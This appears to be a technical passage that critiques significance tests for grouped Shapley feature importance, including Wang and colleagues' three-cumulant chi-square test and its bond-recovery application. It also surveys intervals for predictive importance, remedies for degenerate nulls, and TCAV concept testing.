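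Wang and colleagues' two null hypotheses are that the group's mean score is zero (the group null) and that every member's mean Shapley value is zero (the joint null). Neither implies the other. Suppose the features are independent with mean 1, the baseline is all zeros, and the group is {1, 2}. In the model f = x₁ − x₂, the members' mean Shapley values are +1 and −1, so the joint null is false, but the group's mean score is zero, so the group null is true. In f = −2x₁ − 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃, each member's mean Shapley value is −2 + 6/3 = 0, so the joint null is true. But the group's score includes half of the interaction, with the other half going to feature 3, so its mean is −4 + 3 = −1 and the group null is false.

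The table of credits has K columns, where K is 1 for the group null and the number of members for the joint null. If the columns are the scores of K different groups, the null hypothesis is that all K means are zero, and rejecting it does not identify which groups have nonzero means.

### Replacing the Wald statistic

The standard way to test several means at once is the Wald statistic, also known in this setting as Hotelling's T². Let φ̄ be the list of K average credits and Σ̂ their sample covariance matrix, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The statistic is

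W = S × φ̄ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ̄.

If the credits are uncorrelated, W is the sum of the K squared t-statistics. Σ̂⁻¹ corrects for correlation, so two columns with nearly the same information do not count twice.

The inverse does not exist if K is at least as large as S. With 50 inputs and 100 groups, for example, the credits vary in at most 49 independent directions, and the formula would have to divide by zero in the other 51. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, add that the test already loses power as K approaches S, because the inverse is then very noisy. The inverse can also fail to exist when there are many inputs. A feature that the model never uses gets a credit of zero for every input, and a single column with no variance makes the matrix impossible to invert.

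Wang and colleagues avoid the inverse by using the sum of the squared averages, ‖φ̄‖². This sum is positive even if all the true means are zero. For example, if 20 uncorrelated groups have credits with variance 1 and there are 100 inputs, each average has a variance of 1/100, so the sum is 0.2 on average. The test subtracts an estimate of this amount:

T₁ = ‖φ̄‖² − tr(Σ̂)/S,

where the trace tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the K variances. (The printed formula leaves out the division by S.) The expected value of T₁ is the sum of the squared true means, which is zero only if every mean is zero.

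T₁ also equals the average dot product of two different inputs' credits across the K columns, taken over all pairs of inputs. This is the one-sample form of Chen and Qin's statistic, so the two tests differ mainly in their cutoffs.

Without the inverse, T₁ no longer adjusts for scale. Suppose one of the 20 groups has credits with a standard deviation of 10 and the other 19 have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 inputs, T₁ has a standard deviation of about 1.4 under the null hypothesis and must exceed about 2.9 to be significant. If one of the other 19 groups has a mean credit of 0.5, its t-statistic is 5, which is strong evidence that its mean isn't zero. But it adds only 0.25 to T₁, so the test will usually miss it.

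### Matching three cumulants

Computing a p-value from T₁ requires its distribution under the null hypothesis. If the credits are normally distributed, S‖φ̄‖² has the same distribution as the weighted sum λ₁Z₁² + … + λ_K Z_K², where the Zs are independent standard normal variables. The weights are the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix Σ, which are the variances along its independent directions. The analyst doesn't know these weights, and estimating them individually is difficult when K is large.

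The three-cumulant approximation replaces this sum with β₀ + β₁χ²_d. Here χ²_d is a chi-square variable, which for a whole number d is the sum of d independent squared standard normal variables. The parameters β₀, β₁ and d come from matching the mean, the variance and the third central moment of T₁, which for normal credits are

- mean: 0
- variance: 2 tr(Σ²) / [S(S − 1)]
- third central moment: 8(S − 2) tr(Σ³) / [S²(S − 1)²].

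The traces of Σ² and Σ³ are the sums of the squared and cubed eigenvalues. *HDNRA* (2024), a paper on an R package for such tests, explains that two cumulants are not enough when some weights in the sum are negative, and recommends a third. Some weights are negative here because of the subtracted trace.

For the chi-square side, the variance is 2β₁²d and the third central moment is 8β₁³d. Dividing eight times the cube of the variance by the square of the third moment cancels β₁ and gives

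d = [tr(Σ²)]³ / [tr(Σ³)]² × S(S − 1)/(S − 2)².

The last factor is close to 1 for large S. The test then divides T₁ by its estimated standard deviation and rejects the null hypothesis if the result exceeds (c − d)/√(2d), where c is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom.

The traces have to be estimated from the data, and replacing Σ with Σ̂ overstates them. With 20 uncorrelated groups of variance 1 and 50 inputs, tr(Σ²) is 20 but tr(Σ̂²) averages about 28.6. The test therefore uses corrected estimates, which are unbiased when the credits are normally distributed.

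### Degrees of freedom for 20 groups

Suppose the credits of 20 groups each have variance 1. If they are uncorrelated, all the eigenvalues of Σ are 1, so d is about 20³/20² = 20. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 10.5 and the other 19 are 0.5. Then tr(Σ²) = 115 and tr(Σ³) = 1,160, so d is about 115³/1,160² = 1.13. It is close to 1 because the credits mostly rise and fall together, which makes the sum of their 20 squares behave almost like a single square.

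Chen and Qin's test instead compares the standardised statistic with 1.645, the normal cutoff. At d = 1, the statistic is (Z² − 1)/√2, which exceeds 1.645 when Z² exceeds 3.33. This happens about 6.8% of the time, more than the intended 5%, because 3.33 is below the correct cutoff of 3.84.

The table shows the cutoffs and the actual rejection rates for normal credits and a large number of inputs. The rates come from the exact weighted sum.

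| Correlation between groups | Largest eigenvalue | d | Fitted cutoff | Rejections with the normal cutoff | Rejections with the fitted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1.80 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.01 | 1.97 | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.13 | 2.01 | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 16.2 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 6.8% | 5.0% |

This accounts for most of the excess rejections in Wang and colleagues' simulations, where Chen and Qin's test rejected true null hypotheses 6.5% to 7.1% of the time on average, depending on the correlation.

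Chen and Qin prove that their cutoff is correct in the limit if tr(Σ⁴)/[tr(Σ²)]² approaches zero, which means that the variation is not concentrated in a few directions. For the 20 groups, this ratio is 0.05 without correlation and 0.92 with a correlation of 0.5. *Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Zhang, Wang and Zhu, 2022) shows that d gives the same information. The reference distribution has skewness √(8/d) and approaches a normal distribution only if d grows without limit.

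Unequal variances can also lower d. In the earlier example, where one group has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 19 groups have a standard deviation of 1, d is about 1.01 even though the groups are uncorrelated. A low d therefore does not show that the groups are correlated.

### A term for a few strong effects

A sum over many columns can hide one strong effect among many zeros. Fan, Liao and Yao (2013), in *Power Enhancement in High Dimensional Cross-Sectional Tests*, addressed this problem for asset prices, where a theory may fail for only a few stocks out of hundreds. Their solution is to add a term that is usually zero under the null hypothesis and very large if any single effect is strong:

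J₀ = √K × Σ tᵢ², summed only over columns with |tᵢ| > log(log S) × √(log K).

Here tᵢ is the column's t-statistic, its average divided by the standard error of that average. Fan and colleagues add J₀ to an already standardised statistic. Since J₀ is never negative, the combined test rejects at least as often as the original. They prove that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that J₀ is nonzero goes to zero as the sample size and the number of columns both grow.

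That guarantee can be very inaccurate in small problems. With 20 uncorrelated columns and 100 inputs, the threshold is |t| > 2.64, and at least one column passes it by chance about 15% of the time. With 16 columns and 2,094 inputs, the size of the bond study, this happens about 1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' version, T₀, multiplies the squared threshold by nine and divides each squared average by the variance of the credits instead of the variance of their average. The second change makes the result S times too small. With 20 columns and 100 inputs, T₀ detects an effect only if a group's average credit exceeds 7.9 times the standard deviation of its credits. This corresponds to a t-statistic of 79, an effect so large that it hardly needs a test.

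Restoring the missing factor of S while keeping the nine lowers the requirement to |t| > 7.9. But if the 20 groups have equal variances and no correlation, an effect this strong already raises the standardised T₁ by about 10, far above its cutoff of 1.80. T₀ would then add nothing until there were thousands of groups. It would also miss the smaller group with a t-statistic of 5 in the example with unequal variances, which is the kind of case where an extra term is most useful. Fan and colleagues' original threshold would detect that group but would also produce more false alarms.

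The threshold therefore determines whether the combined test has an advantage over Chen and Qin's. T₁ is essentially their statistic with a stricter cutoff, so on its own it rejects less often than their test.

### A single group

For the group null, K is 1 and T₁ is the squared average minus its estimated variance. Dividing by the standard deviation gives approximately

(t² − 1)/√2,

where t is the ordinary one-sample t-statistic. The fitted d is about 1, so the test rejects if t² exceeds about 3.84, or |t| exceeds 1.96. This is in effect the ordinary two-sided t-test.

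For a single group, the test is no more robust to skewed credits than the t-test, because the two reject for nearly the same samples. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present it as suitable for skewed credits and small samples. The third cumulant does not account for skewness in the credits, because its formula uses only variances and covariances. It describes the skewness that T₁ has when the credits are normal.

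In small samples, the chi-square approximation is slightly worse than the t-test. With 50 inputs and the corrected trace estimates, d is about 1.2 and the cutoff is |t| > 1.95, while the exact t-test for normal credits uses 2.01. The approximation would therefore reject a true null hypothesis about 5.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The added term, T₀, causes a larger problem. Its threshold for a single group is zero because log 1 = 0, with or without the factor of nine, so T₀ is always included. If the analyst restores the missing factor of S, the combined test rejects when (t² − 1)/√2 + t² exceeds 2.01, which happens whenever |t| exceeds 1.26, or about 21% of the time under the null hypothesis. An analyst who tests one group should leave T₀ out.

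### The theorem and its limits

Wang and colleagues' theorem says that the combined test rejects a true joint null with a probability that approaches the chosen level, such as 5%, as both S and K go to infinity. Its main condition has three parts:

- The lists of credits for different inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Each list is a fixed set of means plus a linear mixture of random components, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
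- The components have finite eighth moments, which excludes distributions with very heavy tails, and their joint moments up to the eighth order are the same as if they were independent.

The theorem does not cover the group null, where K stays at 1. It also has limited relevance to small groups, such as one with six members, because it describes the limit as group size goes to infinity.

The theorem is false as stated, because matching three cumulants need not reproduce the whole distribution. *Two-sample Behrens–Fisher problems for high-dimensional data* (Pengfei Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample that applies even to normal data, with K − 1 directions of variance 1 and one of variance √K. As K grows, the fitted d approaches 8. The standardised statistic approaches (Z₁² − 1)/2 + Z₀/√2, where Z₀ and Z₁ are independent standard normal variables, while the fitted distribution approaches (χ²₈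 − 8)/4. The two limits have the same mean, variance and third central moment, but they are different distributions.

In this example, the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 4.3% of the time at the 5% level and about 1.1% of the time at the 1% level. More data does not remove these errors. They are small enough that the approximation can still be useful, but they contradict the claim that the test's size becomes exact.

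The approximation becomes exact when no direction dominates, so that d goes to infinity, and when one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, so that d approaches 1. A constant positive correlation between all pairs of groups leads to the second case as K grows. Simulations that use only this pattern, such as those of Wang and colleagues, are therefore unlikely to reveal the problem when there are many groups.

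Other methods do not fit a chi-square distribution. *Tests for the mean of high-dimensional data* (2026) uses the squared length of the average and approximates its distribution with a bootstrap, which repeatedly generates new samples from the observed data. The paper proves that this approximation works as the number of columns grows, however fast it grows relative to the sample size.

### Errors in the printed formulas

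Much of the derivation closely follows Zhang and colleagues' earlier test of whether two populations have the same covariance matrix. Several errors seem to be left over from that two-sample problem.

- Trace term: the paper prints T₁ as ‖φ̄‖² − tr(Σ̂), without dividing the trace by S. With 20 uncorrelated groups of variance 1 and 100 inputs, this shifts the average of T₁ under the null hypothesis from 0 to −19.8, more than 300 standard deviations below zero. The test would almost never reject. Zhang and colleagues divide each covariance matrix by its sample size, and one formula in the 2025 proof does the same.
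- Standardisation: the theorem compares T₀ + T₁ with a cutoff meant for T₁ divided by its standard deviation. In the same example, the standard deviation is only 0.064, so the comparison is meaningless without the division.
- Effect of nonzero means: the paper splits T₁ into random terms plus tr(Σ²). The last term should be the sum of the squared true means. As printed, it would be positive even under the null hypothesis.
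- Wald statistic: the formula divides φ̄ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ̄ by √S, although the usual statistic multiplies it by S.
- Proof: the argument verifies a moment condition for products of pairs of credits, which a test of covariances needs, instead of for the credits themselves. This gap is easy to repair, because the theorem's assumptions also imply the condition for the credits.

The simulated rejection rates are close to 5%, so the code behind them probably used the correct trace term and standardisation.

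The tree algorithm for computing the group scores has a more basic problem. As mentioned earlier, a split contributes nothing whenever the parent node's value is the weighted average of its children's values. Suppose 100 bonds reach a node and have an average recovery rate of 0.5. If 60 go left with an average of 0.3 and 40 go right with an average of 0.8, the contribution is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0. XGBoost, which Wang and colleagues used for their model, normally shrinks node values towards zero, so the result might not be exactly zero, but any remainder would reflect the amount of shrinkage rather than the importance of the split.

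The printed algorithm also never uses the values of the input being explained. It would give all 2,094 observations the same score, leaving no variation to test. The published figures show a spread of scores, so the code that produced them must differ from the printed algorithm.

Wang and colleagues posted the paper on 6 January 2025. Its public record lists no revised version or journal publication, so these formulas remain uncorrected there. Analysts who want a test of this kind can instead start from a one-sample test from 2022 that also uses a three-cumulant chi-square approximation. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), a book on related methods, describes that test.

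### The bond application

Wang and colleagues applied the test to a model that predicts how much investors recover when a bond defaults. They define the recovery rate as the bond's price seven days after default divided by its face value. The data contain 2,094 observations from 1996 to 2023, with an average recovery rate of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The 98 features form 16 subgroups and five broader groups.

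| Group | Subgroups |
|---|---|
| Bond | Bond properties; currency |
| Firm | Distance to default; short-, medium- and long-term default probability; past default events; country; financial statements; share properties |
| Industry | Industry classification |
| Market | Average distance to default; average default probability; stock market |
| Economy | Macroeconomic indexes; yield spreads |

Distance to default measures how far a firm is from being unable to pay its debts. The average distance to default across markets had the largest mean absolute score of the 16 subgroups, followed by the firm's share properties and its medium-term default probability. Industry and country had the smallest scores. Among the five broader groups, market ranked first, followed by bond and economy, while firm and industry ranked far lower.

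Wang and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent, but the second- and third-ranked subgroups both belong to the firm group, which is near the bottom of the broader ranking. This could happen because credits with opposite signs cancel when the subgroups are combined, or because of errors in the scores.

The choice of null hypothesis changes the conclusion for financial statements and for the firm group as a whole. Wang and colleagues recommend the joint null because combining the members increases the variance, but this is not always an advantage. The table shows the typical value of each statistic for 100 inputs and a group of 20 uncorrelated members, each with a standard deviation of 1, where the group score is the sum of the members' values.

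| True means | Group null: t-statistic (cutoff 1.96) | Joint null: standardised T₁ (cutoff 1.80) |
|---|---|---|
| One member 0.4, the others 0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| All 20 members 0.06 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The joint test is better at detecting one strong member or members whose effects cancel out, while the group test is better at detecting many weak members that push the prediction in the same direction. Choosing between them after seeing which one is significant would raise the false positive rate.

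There are far more observations than features here, so the original reason for avoiding the Wald statistic also does not apply. If the model ignores some features, the covariance matrix could still be impossible to invert, but removing the columns of zeros would fix that.

Wang and colleagues also argue that grouping distributes importance more fairly. The Gini index, which is zero when all shares are equal, fell from 0.70 for individual features to 0.54 for the 16 subgroups and 0.38 for the five groups. But merging features tends to lower this index whether or not the groups are meaningful. For example, if four features have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the index is 0.45. Pairing them in any way gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the index to 0.30.

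The evidence that grouping reduces correlation has a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues compare the determinants of three correlation matrices. A determinant of 1 means no correlation, and 0 means that at least one column is redundant. The determinant was 0.004 for the top 20 features, 0.057 for the 16 subgroups and 0.75 for the five groups. However, the determinant also shrinks as columns are added, even if the correlation between each pair stays the same. If every pair had a correlation of 0.3, the determinants for 20, 16 and 5 columns would be 0.008, 0.026 and 0.53.

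The observations are not independent, which is a more serious concern for the significance results. The 2,094 observations come from 1,638 bonds issued by 576 firms, and bonds from the same firm share many feature values. Bonds that default at the same time also share economic conditions. In the extreme case where every firm has the same number of observations and all of a firm's observations have identical credits, the effective sample size would be 576. The usual standard error would then be too small by a factor of 1.9, and a test of one group at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 30% of the time.

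## Large-sample intervals for absolute and predictive importance

The chi-square test concerns signed means, which can be zero for a group that matters because its positive and negative credits cancel. Other methods estimate quantities without this cancellation, such as the accuracy a group adds to predictions or the average square of its credits. These are zero only if the group is irrelevant in a specific sense, so they are better targets for a significance test. However, they can't be negative, and the usual normal approximation fails when they are zero.

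### Importance as added accuracy

*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) estimates SPVIM, in which v(S) is the best accuracy achievable with only the features in S. Accuracy can mean the share of correct classifications, R² (the share of the outcome's variance explained) or AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). A feature has zero SPVIM only if it adds nothing to any coalition.

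The estimation has four steps:

1. Sample coalitions in proportion to the number of observations n, favouring very small and very large ones.
2. Train a separate model for each distinct coalition.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on data it was not trained on. With five-fold cross-fitting, this means training on four fifths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating the parts.
4. Fit the Shapley values to these accuracies by weighted least squares.

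Errors in the fitted models have little effect on the estimated importance because the target is the accuracy of the best possible model, and accuracy is flat near its maximum. If a model's predictions differ from the best ones by 0.1 (root-mean-square), its mean squared error is only 0.01 above the minimum. The theorem requires the models' errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that their effect on accuracy shrinks faster than the sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/√n. It also requires independent observations and a smooth accuracy measure. Under these conditions, the estimated importance is approximately normal, and its variance comes partly from the observations and partly from the sampling of coalitions.

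Williamson and Feng fitted boosted trees to 1,000 simulated datasets at each of five sample sizes from 500 to 4,000. Only three of the 200 features directly affected the outcome. Coverage of the 95% intervals rose to the nominal level as the samples grew, although the paper plots the coverage without giving numbers. A test at the 5% level rejected at the correct rate for an irrelevant feature. Its power was near 1 for the three direct features (importance 0.19 to 0.29) but low for features only correlated with them (importance at most 0.04).

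The paper extends the definition to groups by making each group a player, which gives Owen's group total for this game. It has no separate theorem for groups, but the same proof applies. Five groups have only 31 nonempty coalitions, so five-fold cross-fitting requires 155 trained networks but no sampling of coalitions.

### Mean square and mean absolute credits

Whitehouse and colleagues instead estimate the mean square and the mean absolute value of SHAP credits under marginal removal. These credits explain the true average outcome for each input, which a fitted model only approximates.

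Squaring the estimated credits is too inaccurate. If the true credit φ is 1 and the estimate φ̂ is 1.1, the square is 1.21. A correction adds 2φ̂(φ − φ̂), which is −0.22, giving 0.99 and reducing the error from 0.21 to 0.01. The true φ is unknown, but the fitted model's contributions with a random background input can stand in for it on average. Another term uses the real outcomes to correct errors in the fitted model. The estimator averages over all pairs of inputs, using each input both as the one being explained and as background. Its standard error therefore includes the background sampling error that an ordinary t-test ignores.

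The mean absolute value is harder to handle than the mean square because |φ| has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|). With β = 10, a credit of 0.5 hardly changes, but a credit of 0.1 becomes 0.076. As the sample grows, β must increase to remove this distortion, but more slowly than √n. If the distribution of credits has a bounded density near zero, the error in the estimated credits must shrink faster than about n^(−3/8), compared with n^(−1/4) for the mean square.

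Both results assume that the mixed inputs created by marginal removal could occur in the data, because otherwise the true average outcome for them is undefined. Two identical features violate this assumption, and so do photographs if no real one combines a zebra's flank with another animal's head. For a fixed network, the analyst can replace the real outcome with the network's output, which is known even for impossible inputs, so the correction based on real outcomes is unnecessary.

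The theorems imply correct coverage in large samples, but the paper doesn't test the intervals in simulations. Its experiment measures how well neural networks learn the credits of one of five features. With 20,000 samples, the mean squared error was 0.141 for the corrected method trained on all the data and 0.288 for an uncorrected method that split the data. Because the methods differ in both the correction and the use of data, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the correction.

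### Variance explained under conditional removal

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) measures how much knowing a feature reduces the squared error in predicting a model's output f(X). The resulting Shapley values are the Shapley effects described earlier, because any reduction in this error is an equal increase in the variance explained.

With R², Williamson and Feng's measure is conditional, like Gnasso's, although Gnasso describes it as tied to marginal removal. This is because the best prediction from the features in a coalition S is the average outcome given those features. If f is the true average outcome given all the features, the two measures differ only by a factor, the variance of the outcome. Their estimators are very different, since Williamson and Feng train a new model for each coalition, while Gnasso keeps f and models the distribution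 of the features with a copula, a function that describes their dependence separately from their individual distributions.

The estimator draws missing features from this distribution and averages f over the draws. Noise in the average inflates the squared error. With 20 draws and a conditional output variance of 1, for example, it adds 0.05. Gnasso avoids this by splitting the draws into two batches and multiplying their errors instead of squaring one. The noise in the two batches is independent, so it adds nothing to the product on average. The theorem requires the error in the fitted copula to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) and assumes that the importance scores of individual inputs vary.

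The main simulation uses f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and five independent features, two of which are irrelevant. With 500 inputs, the 95% intervals covered the true values in 91% to 96% of 100 runs. Coverage was much worse when x₁ and x₂ were correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage was 73% for x₁ and 68% for x₂, and more data reduced it further for x₁.

The small number of sampled feature orders would explain these figures more simply than the reason Gnasso gives, which is that conditional distributions are hard to estimate when features are nearly identical. The estimator samples only 30 orders for each of three folds and uses the same orders for every input in a fold. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ adds 8.41 to the variance explained when it comes before x₂, but only 0.76 when it comes after. With 90 orders in total, the random choice of orders alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of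 0.40. More inputs do not reduce this noise, and the reported standard error leaves it out, so the table adds it.

| Inputs | Reported standard error | Predicted spread with order noise | Actual spread | Coverage for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 46% |

Gnasso tested more orders and found no improvement, but used only independent features, for which the order makes no difference in a linear model. The paper recommends grouping highly correlated features but doesn't test this. Grouping x₁ and x₂ should work well here, because the group adds 8.6 in every order. With only a few groups, an analyst can also evaluate every coalition and avoid the noise from sampling orders.

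A wrong model of the features can also reduce coverage. When Gnasso generated x₁ and x₂ with a kind of dependence that the fitted copula could not represent, coverage fell to 80% and 88%.

### Why the normal approximation fails at zero

Suppose an analyst tests whether a mean μ is zero by constructing a 95% interval for μ². The estimate is the squared sample mean x̄², and the usual formula gives a standard error of 2|x̄|s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the data. The interval excludes zero only if the ordinary t-statistic exceeds 3.92 in absolute value. When μ is zero, this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, rather than the intended 1 in 20. The test also loses power. If μ is three standard errors from zero, this test detects it only 18% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary test.

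The standard error formula is based on the slope of μ², which is zero at μ = 0. In this case, which statisticians call a degenerate null, only a squared error remains, which is much smaller and has a chi-square distribution instead of a normal one.

The same thing happens with predictive importance. If a group is irrelevant, the best models with and without it make identical predictions, so their errors cancel for every observation. The estimated difference then depends only on small errors in the fitted models, which the normal approximation does not account for. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that a related test becomes severely conservative for this reason. Averaging over many training-test splits does not always solve this. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proves a central limit theorem for such averages, but gives an example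 where the limiting variance is zero if the features have no predictive power.

Gnasso's theorem assumes positive variance, which excludes this case. In the simulation, the test rejected a true null hypothesis in 4 of 80 runs (5%). With so few runs, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

### Sample splitting, a variance floor and the bootstrap

One remedy is to measure accuracy with the group on one set of observations and without it on another, so that the errors no longer cancel. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) develops a test for the accuracy lost when features are left out, and *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) describes a version that uses independent halves of the data.

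Splitting the data can greatly reduce the test's power. Suppose the outcome has normal noise with variance 1, and removing a group raises the mean squared error by 0.05. With 1,000 observations and nearly perfect models, comparing both models on the same observations gives a typical z-statistic of 3.5. Evaluating them on separate halves reduces it to 0.5, because the noise in the outcomes no longer cancels. The split test would need about 41 times as much data to reach 3.5.

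Williamson and Feng split the data differently. To add ordinary sampling noise, they add the accuracy of a model with no features to the estimated importance, then subtract the same accuracy measured on other data. This works for classification accuracy, since the share of the most common class varies between samples. But a model with no features has an R² of about 0 and an AUC of 0.5 in every sample, so the split adds almost no noise for these measures. The test then relies on noise from sampling coalitions, which disappears when there are few enough groups to evaluate every coalition. For concept groups, it would be safer to use one half of the data to estimate the average accuracy of coalitions that include the group, and the other half for coalitions that exclude it.

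*A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* warns that splitting can also leave a bias, because errors in models trained on separate halves of the data no longer cancel. This should not affect Williamson and Feng's measure, because each accuracy is at its own maximum, where small model errors have little effect.

Whitehouse and colleagues suggest putting a floor on the variance by using the larger of the estimated standard deviation and a fixed number c. (The printed formula takes the smaller one, which would set a ceiling instead.) In large samples, the interval then almost always covers zero when importance is zero. However, the floor widens the intervals for weak effects. With 1,000 inputs and c = 0.5, the margin of error is at least 0.031, even if the true standard deviation is 0.1 and a margin of 0.006 would be enough. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025)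 instead adds a correction to the variance and proves that the power of its test approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, avoid the degeneracy by testing whether the whole credit function φ(x) is zero under conditional removal. An estimate of this function can be too high or too low at each input, so it still has ordinary random variation when the true function is zero. The method smooths the function, measures its overall size, and uses the bootstrap to find how large it could be by chance. In the simple example, this would correspond to comparing n x̄²/s² with a chi-square cutoff of 3.84, which is the ordinary test of μ.

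The bootstrap has a large advantage for weak effects. Halving all the credits divides their mean square by four, while the margin of error under a split or a variance floor shrinks only as 1/√n. Detecting credits half as large therefore requires about 16 times as much data with those remedies, but only about four times as much with the bootstrap.

Morzywołek and colleagues simulated differences in treatment effects between patients, with 1,000 simulations at each sample size from 250 to 2,000 and five or ten features. The test controlled false positives well but had low power in small samples. In a comparison of leave-one-out tests, a competing method had more power against rapidly oscillating effects, which smoothing partly hides, but it produced too many false positives. The paper also gives formulas for ordinary prediction but does not simulate it.

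### New inputs, new data and new training runs

An interval accounts only for the sources of randomness included in its calculation. For a fixed network, the randomness comes from which inputs are sampled, and more inputs make the interval narrower.

Williamson and Feng's intervals, like those of Whitehouse and colleagues, concern the relation between features and real outcomes. Their theorems treat the data used to train the models as part of the sample and require the errors from training to become negligible. Gnasso's theorem also allows f to be a fitted model, but the estimator does not correct for errors in it. If the true function is 2x₁ and the fitted one is 2.1x₁, where x₁ has variance 1, the importance is 4.41 instead of 4. The flatness that protects accuracy measures does not reduce this error. Gnasso's intervals are therefore best read as describing the fitted model.

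Neither kind of interval accounts for variation between training runs. As in the earlier example with two almost equal features, two runs could produce networks that make nearly the same predictions but rely on the features differently. An analyst could obtain a narrow and correct interval for each network, and the two intervals might not overlap.

To estimate how much a group's importance varies when the model is retrained, the analyst has to retrain it several times. Suppose five runs give a group an importance of 0.10, 0.02, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.09, each with a margin of error of 0.01. A 95% interval for the average over runs, based on the variation between them, is about 0.02 to 0.14. If all five runs use the same training data, this interval still accounts only for differences due to random starting weights and similar choices.

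The target also affects how much results depend on the type of model. Williamson and Feng analysed 4,000 intensive care records with boosted trees and with ensembles of neural networks. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.71 for their measure and 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP values. The two models may have used different features, so the lower figure does not mean that SHAP was wrong about either one.

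### Which results cover groups

| Method | Result for groups | Evidence with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson and Feng | Carries over with each group as a player | Single features in hospital data |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Carries over with each group as a player | Learning one feature's credits, without intervals |
| Gnasso | Carries over with each group as a player | None |
| Morzywołek and colleagues | Proved for any fixed weights on coalitions | None |

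The last theorem is the most general. It covers group totals and the Owen values of individual members, because both are weighted sums of coalition values.

The closest test of groups with neural networks, from Chamma, Thirion and Engemann's *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, does not use Shapley values. It replaces a group's values with random ones that preserve its relation to the other groups, then measures how much the network's error increases. In simulations with 1,000 observations of 50 variables in ten groups, with correlations of 0.8 within groups and up to 0.8 between them, the test kept false positives at 5%. Ordinary shuffling, which ignores the relation between groups, produced too many false positives when the groups were highly correlated.

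The features were columns of a table, grouped the same way in every observation, unlike the regions of a photograph. None of these studies measures the coverage of intervals for the group totals of concepts in a neural network.

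## Testing whether predictions depend on a concept

The intervals in the previous section measure how much a group adds to predictions. Other tests check only whether a network's output depends on a named concept, such as stripes or a tail. Some work for a single photograph, but each defines "depends" differently.

### TCAV and random photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed an early test called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It has three steps:

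1. Collect photographs that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the activity in one layer of the network. This gives a direction for "striped" in that layer.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a small step in this direction raises the network's zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it does.

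Any set of photographs produces a direction, but the direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test the null hypothesis that the average TCAV score is 0.5 with a t-test. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* gives an example with ten random sets of 50 images, in which the scores for "striped" and "zigzagged" are statistically significant for zebras, but the score for "dotted" is not.

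A concept can score 0.5 and still affect predictions strongly. For example, a step towards stripes could strongly raise the zebra score for half the photographs and strongly lower it for the rest. Because the concept's score ignores the size of each change, a concept can also score 1 when its effect is small.

Meaningless concepts can also pass the test. Suppose the zebra score is a linear function of the layer's activity, as it is for the last layer of many networks. Moving in a given direction then raises the score for every photograph or for none, so each run gives a TCAV score of 1 or 0. Suppose also that the "concept" is a fixed set of 50 random photographs, and that each run compares it with a new set of 50 random photographs, using the difference between their average activities as the direction. If the fixed set has a higher average zebra score than 70% of random sets, about 70% of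 runs give a TCAV score of 1, and a t-test over 500 runs easily rejects an average of 0.5. Since the fixed set's percentile among random sets is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, about 90% of such concepts would pass.

This is an extreme case, because in earlier layers the effect of a direction varies between photographs. But repeated runs never account for the choice of concept photographs. A better test would treat many random sets of photographs as concepts, calculate an average score for each, and check whether the score for "striped" is more extreme than nearly all of those scores.

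The random photographs also cause instability. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of the concept direction shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N random examples, and their results on images, text, tables and image-text models were consistent with this. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to inputs for which a step along the concept direction has almost no effect, so a tiny change in the direction can reverse the sign of that effect. If the effect is small but not exactly zero, enough random examples should eventually settle the sign, so some of these plateaus may be temporary.

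Averaging the score over several runs reduces its variance in proportion to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using a fixed supply of random examples for several modest runs rather than one large one. They also summarise earlier findings that the direction for a concept can change with the layer, the set of concept photographs, and the position of the concept in the image, changes that using more random examples does not prevent.

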